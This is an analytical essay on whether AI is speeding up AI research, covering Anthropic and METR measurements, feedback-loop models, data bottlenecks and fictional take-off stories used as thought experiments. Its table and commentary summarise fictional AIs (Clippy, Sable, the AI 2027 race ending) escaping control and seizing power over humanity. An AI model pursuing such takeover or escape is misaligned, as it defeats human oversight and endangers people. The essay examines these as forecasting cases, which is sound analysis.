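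*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower types. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude rated each type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. It led 26 per cent of the work and at least collaborated on over 90 per cent, but did none of it fully autonomously.

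A model may rate its own company's models too high or too low. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level, because the same bias would affect both months. But a task counts as led only once Claude passes a threshold, so a modest improvement could have moved many tasks across it at once.

Anthropic's figures on code don't depend on a model's judgement. The company reported in an October securities filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put the share at over 80 per cent in May. The two percentages may not be comparable, since the May figure covers only code merged into production, and the company's leaders were already giving 90 per cent or more for all code, including scripts and experiments. The amount of code per engineer was 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter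 of 2026 and, according to the filing, over 45 times that level in the third.

OpenAI's statements are harder to turn into numbers. By September its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI. According to a social media post quoted in the introduction to Naam's September essay, OpenAI's Noam Brown called AI research by AI the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. Lermen (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had predicted an AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In May, Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gave at least a 60 per cent chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Pachocki and Clark know a great deal that outsiders don't, but their forecasts are about what their own companies are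 trying to achieve, so the forecasts are weak evidence of how fast research is moving now.

### Why 45 times the code doesn't mean 45 times the progress

The share of tasks that AI leads, the amount of code and the speed of progress can grow at very different rates. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now takes none, while the other 74 per cent takes as long as before, research goes only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also makes the remaining work go 1.5 times as fast, research as a whole goes about twice as fast, so the 26 per cent figure alone does not determine the speed-up.

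Writing more code does not necessarily produce much more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. They studied software in general, not AI research, but Anthropic has a similar problem. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

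Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code meant for Anthropic's research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives their total output as the square root of their code output:

*output per researcher = √8 ≈ 2.8*

Research also needs compute, which AI assistance doesn't supply. Kwa used an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55. That turns 2.8 into 1.8. The same two steps give the other rows below:

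| Anthropic's code | Code per engineer | Output per researcher | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, as reported | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Second quarter, if AI code is 1.83 times as long-winded | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Third quarter, as reported | 45 | 6.7 | 2.8 |

The correction in the second row comes from an early-2025 experiment in which developers using AI wrote more lines for each task. Kwa considers the correction a shaky estimate. He also suspects that people now generate code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code for an elaborate diagram of a project's tasks, and that some of it is worth little.

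The third row is the least reliable. With an eightfold rise in code, Kwa's answer happens to be about the same whether extra code is a good or a poor substitute for other research work, but with a 45-fold rise it depends heavily on that assumption. A more than fivefold increase in code from one quarter to the next also probably overstates the increase in useful work.

Surveys of researchers also have problems. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer of 130 research employees in March 2026, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey by the company for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. People can also badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made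 them about 20 per cent slower.

### What METR found at Anthropic

A better method is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

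METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues used this guess to get their figure of 1.7 for AI's effect. The researchers confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). They also found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. They understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's staff described "signs of life".

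The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The tests also mostly cover well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade.

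Outsiders can see less of the acceleration than METR could. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that unreleased models make it untenable to explain the evidence as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. Someone who looked only at public models, he says, could still argue for that explanation. The public has to take part of the conclusion on trust, because Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report, saying the evidence could help other AI developers.

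An earlier speed-up in AI progress had a different cause, the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that three of four measures of AI capabilities had accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning puzzles that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

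This earlier change could account for some of METR's result. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's baseline covers about 11 months before it and 8 months after. If reasoning models improve 2.5 times as fast as earlier models, the average pace over the baseline is 1.6 times the old pace. Continuing at the reasoning models' pace would then look like a speed-up of about 1.5 times, even if AI were doing no more research than before. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores, which would raise the baseline and make this effect smaller. The published scores don't rule out this explanation, though internal data that METR's researchers saw may do so.

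Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. The company reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version of Anthropic's report was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In its autumn filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible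 that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### The case for years of progress in months

Some observers think these figures show the start of the feedback loop that Good described. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University technology policy centre CSET, notes that others see AI as a more ordinary research tool, comparable to a spreadsheet that replaces paper.

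GovAI's September paper gives reasons to take the feedback loop seriously. AI is already taking over research tasks, and some experts think it could do all of them within a few years. The equivalent of millions of extra researchers would then make AI more efficient, so the same chips could run an even larger AI workforce. The paper argues, on preliminary evidence, that this growth could outweigh the rising difficulty of research and the tasks that remain hard to automate.

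*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes a scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. If that means four weeks, progress would be 13 times as fast as before. METR estimates a speedup of about 2 times at Anthropic. The paper doesn't present an explosion as certain, and it lists a shortage of compute, long training runs, diminishing returns and tasks that still need humans among the things that could prevent one.

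Governments have a good reason to prepare for an intelligence explosion without waiting for proof. A feedback loop in AI research that was going to explode would look at first like one that was going to fade, and governments might have only weeks to act once the difference was obvious. But this doesn't make an explosion more likely. The claim that AI's gains would outpace the difficulty of research still rests mostly on models like Davidson and Houlden's, in which small changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

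### Naam's estimate of the loop

Naam thinks current data show that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. He argues that maintaining the current pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

A simple example shows how both could be true while progress stays fast. Suppose each step in AI's ability takes 15 per cent more research effort than the last. If each step also makes research 15 per cent more productive, every step takes the same amount of time. If it makes research only 3 per cent more productive, each step takes almost 12 per cent longer than the last, and the eleventh takes about three times as long as the first. A company can offset this slowdown by adding researchers and chips, as AI companies have been doing very quickly.

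The 15 per cent in this example is the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their figures allow a rough check on Naam's conclusion. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast and the gain was spread evenly over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, each point added about 3.4 per cent. To reach the threshold, the loop would need to be over four times as strong, close to the lower end of Naam's range. If the whole gain came from the last eight points, each added 6.9 per cent, and the loop would need to be only about twice as strong.

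Even using METR's estimate, this check puts the loop below the threshold. But a factor of 2 is a much smaller margin than a factor of 10, and better models could close it. Naam published his figure in September, more than a month before METR reported its results, and argued then that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. He accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

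### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, agrees that AI is improving itself but expects much of the gain to be lost. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, he argues that a runaway loop requires models to keep producing better models, each improvement to be bigger than the last, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions. He expects progress to look, in hindsight, closer to linear than exponential.

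Lambert argues that AI is best at improving one score at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He recalls that automated machine learning caused excitement when he was a doctoral student but never changed his job. He expects language models to do much more, but he doesn't think they will soon replace the best researchers.

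Anthropic's own tests show how good AI has become at narrow research tasks. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak AI supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The solution also didn't transfer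 cleanly to full-size models, which is the kind of loss Lambert predicts.

Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of ever more agents. A researcher can gain a lot from running three or four at once, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to try similar solutions. He expects progress to depend on the intuition of the best few researchers and on the time their experiments take.

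This objection would be much weaker if AI could choose the tasks. Anthropic tested that ability on 129 real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude judged the model's suggestion better than the human's choice in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. But in 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the model's suggestion better only about 20 per cent of the time. AI was becoming useful for catching researchers' mistakes but was still far from matching their best decisions.

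Anthropic replies to sceptics that progress in AI rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Most of it comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI can't speed up research without good judgement of its own. It is a weaker reply to Lambert, who already expects faster engineering and automated small experiments but doubts that they will produce a new approach comparable to the invention of reasoning models. Anthropic's figures don't show AI producing one.

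### Will useful data run short?

A shortage of data could also slow progress. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out the dispute. AI can generate its own training material for mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. It can also practise very quickly in simulated environments, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours. Tom Davidson expects automated researchers to find ways for AI to learn from much less data. Humans already learn this way, since a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. An AI that learned as efficiently could pick up most other skills from a few real examples.

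Tom Reed, formerly of GovAI, argues that much of the data AI would need doesn't exist yet. Skills such as running a huge computing cluster or making chips depend on knowledge that people have never written down. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed thinks AI developers would first need months of recordings. He expects their first attempt to fail and learning to use the recordings to take more time. He thinks many small delays like these will stretch a take-off by several years.

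Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, already sees a shortage of experts. His team makes environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions, and only a limited number of people are good enough at writing such instructions to help design the environments. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent, because they have taken decades to develop while AlphaZero needed only hours.

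The data problem is much more serious for chip-making, driving and medicine than for AI research. A software intelligence explosion needs only the skills used to improve software, and AI companies have detailed records of their own researchers at work. Anthropic's 129 wrong turns came from such records. The largest decisions are harder to learn from, because a company trains only a few leading models a year. It has few examples of which choices work at full scale, and each new example takes a great deal of compute. Reed's argument is therefore a good reason to expect AI's research judgement to improve more slowly than its coding, and a better reason to expect a delay between superhuman AI researchers and AI that can do everything else.

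Davidson and Reed disagree mostly about timing. Davidson thinks AI could start to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the sceptics expect that to take perhaps five years, twenty years or longer.

### Telling a compounding loop from a leaky one

A doubling of Anthropic's pace fits both views. GovAI's authors would expect it on the way to an explosion, and Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step. They differ about what should happen next:

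| Measurement | If gains compound | If gains leak away |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in capability scores | Keeps getting bigger | Settles at a new steady rate |
| Research speed gained per point of ability | Holds up or rises | Falls |
| Work that is hard to grade | Speeds up soon after coding and mathematics | Stays near its earlier trend |
| More AI researchers on the same chips | Bring much faster progress | Add little |
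| Human expertise needed for new training data | Falls | Keeps rising |

So far, only the first row is supported by much data. Progress at Anthropic is very probably faster than the earlier trend, by a factor that may be nearer 1.4 than 2, and AI is probably one of the main causes. Nobody has shown that the pace keeps rising as the models improve. There is less evidence on hard-to-grade work. Human judges have accepted AI's work on a steeply rising share of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but the index dates only from October 2025, so it can't show whether progress is faster than in earlier years.

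Companies could make the first row easier to check. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its final training. He suggested that companies set common limits on it and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026) responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's own curve and discusses the measure's drawbacks. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it could miss an acceleration in the skills that matter most for AI research.

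A GovAI paper recommends that governments require regular reports on the pace of progress, the degree of automation, research spending and the use of AI in important research decisions. Another year of capability scores alone might not show whether progress is still accelerating. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, it will make two years' worth of progress by October 2027. If the pace climbs steadily from two to four times the old rate, it will make about 2.9 years' worth. METR's confidence interval for the past year ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so an equally precise measurement could fail to distinguish the two cases.

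## What a story can show about the speed of progress

Researchers may need more than another year of measurements to tell whether the gains from AI systems doing AI research are compounding, but a novelist can describe either outcome today. The table compares the fictional take-offs with two futures without one.

| Story | What starts the rise | Length of a cycle | Source of computing power | Who keeps the gains | What limits the rise |
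|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blood Music" | Intelligent cells enter a human body | One cell division | Living flesh | The cells | The supply of living matter |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Explorers restart an ancient program | None, since the program was already superintelligent | Machines at the archive | The Blight | Physical laws of the inner Zones |
| *A Deepness in the Sky* | It never starts | Not applicable | Ordinary computers | Nobody | Software stops improving |
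| *Accelerando* | No single event | Not given, but the rise takes decades | Dismantled planets | Many competing minds | Slow construction, then lack of matter |
| Lem's Golem XIV | Golem rebuilds its own mind | One crossing of a "zone of silence" | Its own hardware | Two machines, separately | Every step is a gamble |
| "Understand" | An experimental drug | One dose | A human brain | Two patients | The brain's capacity, then a murder |
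| *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | It never starts | Perhaps 20 years of upbringing | Commercial platforms | Nobody | Time and a lack of customers |
| Tegmark's Prometheus | A secret team launches an AI that programs AI | About an hour | One private cluster | The team | Engineers need time to build what it designs |
| Gwern's Clippy | A lucky choice in a routine experiment | Rounds of search, then days of training | Computers across the internet | Clippy | Nothing before it controls the Earth |
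| Sable | A 16-hour run on 200,000 chips | One night, then a three-year wait | Its developer's chips, then a hidden 2,000 | Sable | Fear that a successor would want different things |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A company automates its programmers | One to five months between milestones | The company's data centres | One company, then its AI | Nothing before superintelligence |

In the stories with sudden take-offs, the hardware already exists. Bear's cells have flesh to convert, Prometheus has its cluster and Clippy has the internet, whereas the machines in *Accelerando* must first take planets apart. Much of the speed therefore comes from the hardware the author provides at the start. Critics of models of a software intelligence explosion object that compute is scarce, and the same objection can also be raised against Prometheus and Sable.

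Sudden take-offs in these stories usually have one winner, while the slow one has many competitors. This fits the argument that a fast enough self-improvement loop gets too far ahead for leaks to help rivals catch up, but a single winner also makes a simpler plot. In several stories, the people responsible don't know what they have begun. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* notes this of the scientists who trigger the Blight, and it is also true of the researcher who runs Clippy's first experiment and the company that trains Sable.

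In most of these stories, research doesn't get harder as the AI improves. The main exceptions are Vinge's stagnant software and Lem's zones. In the other stories, the limits mostly come from outside the self-improvement loop, such as a murder or a shortage of matter. Readers therefore learn little from most of these stories about the returns to research, which determine the outcome in growth models.

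A story also gives only a rough idea of speed. In the 2003 notes to *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Vinge used "Blood Music" as an example of a take-off lasting "a few hundred hours", which could mean two weeks. In 2005 he used it as an example of one lasting perhaps less than 100 hours.

### Stories as thought experiments

Philosophers often test an idea on an imaginary case, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, argue that science fiction works in a similar way but adds useful detail. They cite research suggesting that people imagine the near future in concrete but conventional terms, and the distant future more creatively but vaguely. Fiction can be both concrete and creative. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War*, soldiers spend months away while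 centuries pass on Earth, and each time they return, food prices, medicine and language have become stranger. Readers could calculate the number of years from physics, but the novel helps them imagine what coming home would be like.

Working out a story's details can also show whether its assumptions are consistent. Suppose an author writes that an AI's ability doubles every day and that it needs a week to train each successor. Both can be true only if each successor is 2⁷, or 128, times as able as the last. The author then needs to explain where such a large gain comes from.

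*Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology* (Uckelman, 2024) argues that writing fiction can itself be a philosophical method. The *AI 2027* team worked somewhat like this, writing their scenario one period at a time. Tegmark gives each redesign about an hour, which readers can question, whereas Good's four-line argument includes no such estimate.

Stories can also help readers imagine unfamiliar possibilities. De Smedt and De Cruz complain that philosophers tend to divide a debate into two opposing camps too early. They cite an experiment in which people who had just read fiction were less inclined than readers of non-fiction to agree with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". The debate over hard and soft take-off has two such camps, but some of the stories fit neither. Prometheus becomes superintelligent quickly but takes years to change the world, while Sable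 defeats humanity before becoming superintelligent.

Their case applies only partly to the speed of AI progress, however. Much of it concerns empathy, which may help a reader judge whether to sacrifice one person for five but won't help anyone estimate how fast software improves. One of their examples also shows how an author can choose conditions that favor the idea being tested. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* portrays a libertarian colony where unjustly inherited wealth is hardly a problem, because everyone's ancestors arrived recently as convicts with nothing. Tegmark similarly makes it easier for Prometheus to succeed by giving it no serious rival.

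*Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* objects more broadly that fiction contains variables an experiment must exclude, and so should bias readers more than a bare thought experiment does. A reader can reduce this problem by removing the characters and scenery and looking at what is left. According to *Introduction* (2018), an overview of the field, the philosopher John Norton thinks that thought experiments are just arguments, while James Robert Brown thinks that some of them let people "see" new laws of nature. Norton's view seems better for questions of speed, since nobody can perceive a generation time by imagining it. The argument left over from Clippy's story includes Good's disputed premise that gains don't shrink too quickly.

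### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky objects to treating stories as if they were observations. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he recalls a discussion of the intelligence explosion in which someone said that Vinge didn't seem to expect brain–computer interfaces to raise intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't all that powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. Vinge may have made Tunç weak for reasons unrelated to his forecast.

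A storyteller has to choose one outcome, whereas a forecaster can assign probabilities to many. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. Tegmark had to say when Prometheus 2.0 was finished in his story, and he chose 10 a.m., although a reasonable range of estimates might have run from minutes to years.

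Yudkowsky thinks most of the work in forecasting is finding the possibilities that deserve attention. He calls the future shown in the film *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition, roughly one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. Narrowing those down to four would take 98 bits of evidence. Anyone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the work of narrowing them down.

Interviews with 60 students in Budapest support part of his complaint. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked the students to imagine good and bad futures with AI, however unlikely. Many drew on *Terminator* and other films for the bad futures, and about a third used a film as shorthand. Their good futures were mostly brief and abstract. The students didn't usually treat the films as predictions, though they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. Films can therefore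 affect what people are able to picture even when they aren't taken as predictions. De Smedt and De Cruz describe a more direct effect. In a 2003 experiment, people picked up "facts" that the researchers had made up from a story, then said they had already known them.

A story can still illustrate an argument that doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky himself later co-wrote the story of Sable, in a book that makes its argument separately. People can also compare the dates in *AI 2027* with events, but then the evidence comes from the events rather than the story.

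### Why added detail persuades

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimates were 0.47 per cent for both events and 0.14 per cent for the suspension.

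Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a cause for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe. Each group saw only one of the two questions, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion, as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*.

Perhaps the first group of forecasters hadn't thought of an invasion, and the longer question alerted the second group, who gave the higher figure, to a real danger. In that case 0.14 per cent was too low an estimate for the suspension. Someone who finishes Gwern's story may likewise be right to raise their estimate of a hard take-off, because he has described a route they hadn't considered. But they would be wrong to think that his route is more likely than a hard take-off by any route at all.

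According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect themselves. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second, narrower group. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25 per cent did.

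Readers can use the same method on a take-off story. Suppose it has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Out of 100 imaginary worlds where the story could begin, 90 get past the first step, 59 past the fifth and 35 past the tenth. Each step is likely, but the whole story fails about two times in three. Adding an eleventh step that is just as likely may make the story more convincing, but its chance of coming true falls to 31 per cent.

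### What drama does to the timetable

Hermann (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* that science fiction tells human dramas and gives AI whatever abilities the plot needs. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, likewise found that popular portrayals tend towards extremes of hope or fear. A sudden take-off makes a good opening scene. It is much harder to write an exciting story about companies slowly reorganising around better software, so fiction probably depicts sudden take-offs more often than their likelihood warrants.

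But drama can also slow a fictional take-off. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such a film wouldn't be much fun to watch, even if its ending were more probable than a victory over robot warriors. Sable's slow self-improvement and Vinge's Zones both leave room for a story about people. A reader therefore can't correct for drama just by assuming that a real take-off would be slower than a fictional one.

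### Minds cleverer than their authors

In the 1960s Vinge proposed a story about a superintelligent person to the magazine editor John W. Campbell. Chiang says in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents* that Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To know what a far more intelligent mind would do, an author would have to be about as intelligent as that mind.

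Writers have found ways around the problem. Chiang writes that the usual one is to kill the superintelligent character early, as J. D. Beresford did in *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), generally considered the first novel about superintelligence. In Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935), some of the superhumans stay in hiding and have little effect on the world. The science fiction encyclopedia entry *Singularity* lists other methods. Writers can describe a smaller increase in intelligence, such as that of a chimpanzee linked to a computer, or let ordinary people watch from outside, as Stross does in *Accelerando*. They can also set the story long after the take-off, or end it just before. Vinge's characters in *Marooned in Realtime* miss the event because they are in suspended animation when the rest of humanity disappears.

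These methods often leave out the period that matters for judging speed. Golem falls silent as it tries to rise, and Gwern leaves the headings after "1 Month" empty. Stories are therefore more informative about the start of a take-off, including who notices it and what hardware is available, than about how fast a superhuman mind would improve.

James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's objection silly in *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025). He argues that writers can extend abilities that some people already have. Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, for example, is about people who need less sleep and so have more time to learn and work. This is a good answer for minds slightly above the human level, which matter most at the start of a take-off, but it doesn't help with the later stages.

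The limit also affects which kind of superintelligence writers portray. A writer can spend a month on a plan and then say that the AI thought of it in a second, but can't invent an idea that is beyond human understanding. Vinge observed that many speculations about superintelligence seem to be about his "weak" kind, a human-like mind running faster. If stories have led people to picture superintelligence mainly as speed, people may expect a take-off to look more like sped-up ordinary research than it would.

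### When many routes lead to the same place

Defenders of take-off stories can accept that any one plot is improbable and reply that the outcome doesn't depend on that plot. Tversky and Kahneman give this reply some support. They warned that scenarios lead people to judge an outcome reached by one chain of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Vinge made a version of the reply in 1993, when he said that having several routes to superhuman intelligence was a reason to be confident it would arrive.

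Suppose there are four routes, each with a 35 per cent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.65⁴, or about 82 per cent. If all four also need a condition that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the total falls to 41 per cent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 50. Vinge's routes have this weakness, because he says even the biological one depends indirectly on better computer hardware.

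The reply is fair when the routes lead to the disputed outcome and don't share the same doubtful steps. It works better for the claim that AI will eventually far surpass people than for the claim that it will do so within days. Prometheus begins with a deliberate plan and Clippy with an accident, but both depend on very short cycles and gains that don't fade, so having two stories adds little support for those assumptions.

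People who expect gradual progress can use the reply too. Scarce compute, long training runs, missing data or the rising difficulty of research might each stretch a take-off over years. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that none of them would is only 24 per cent.
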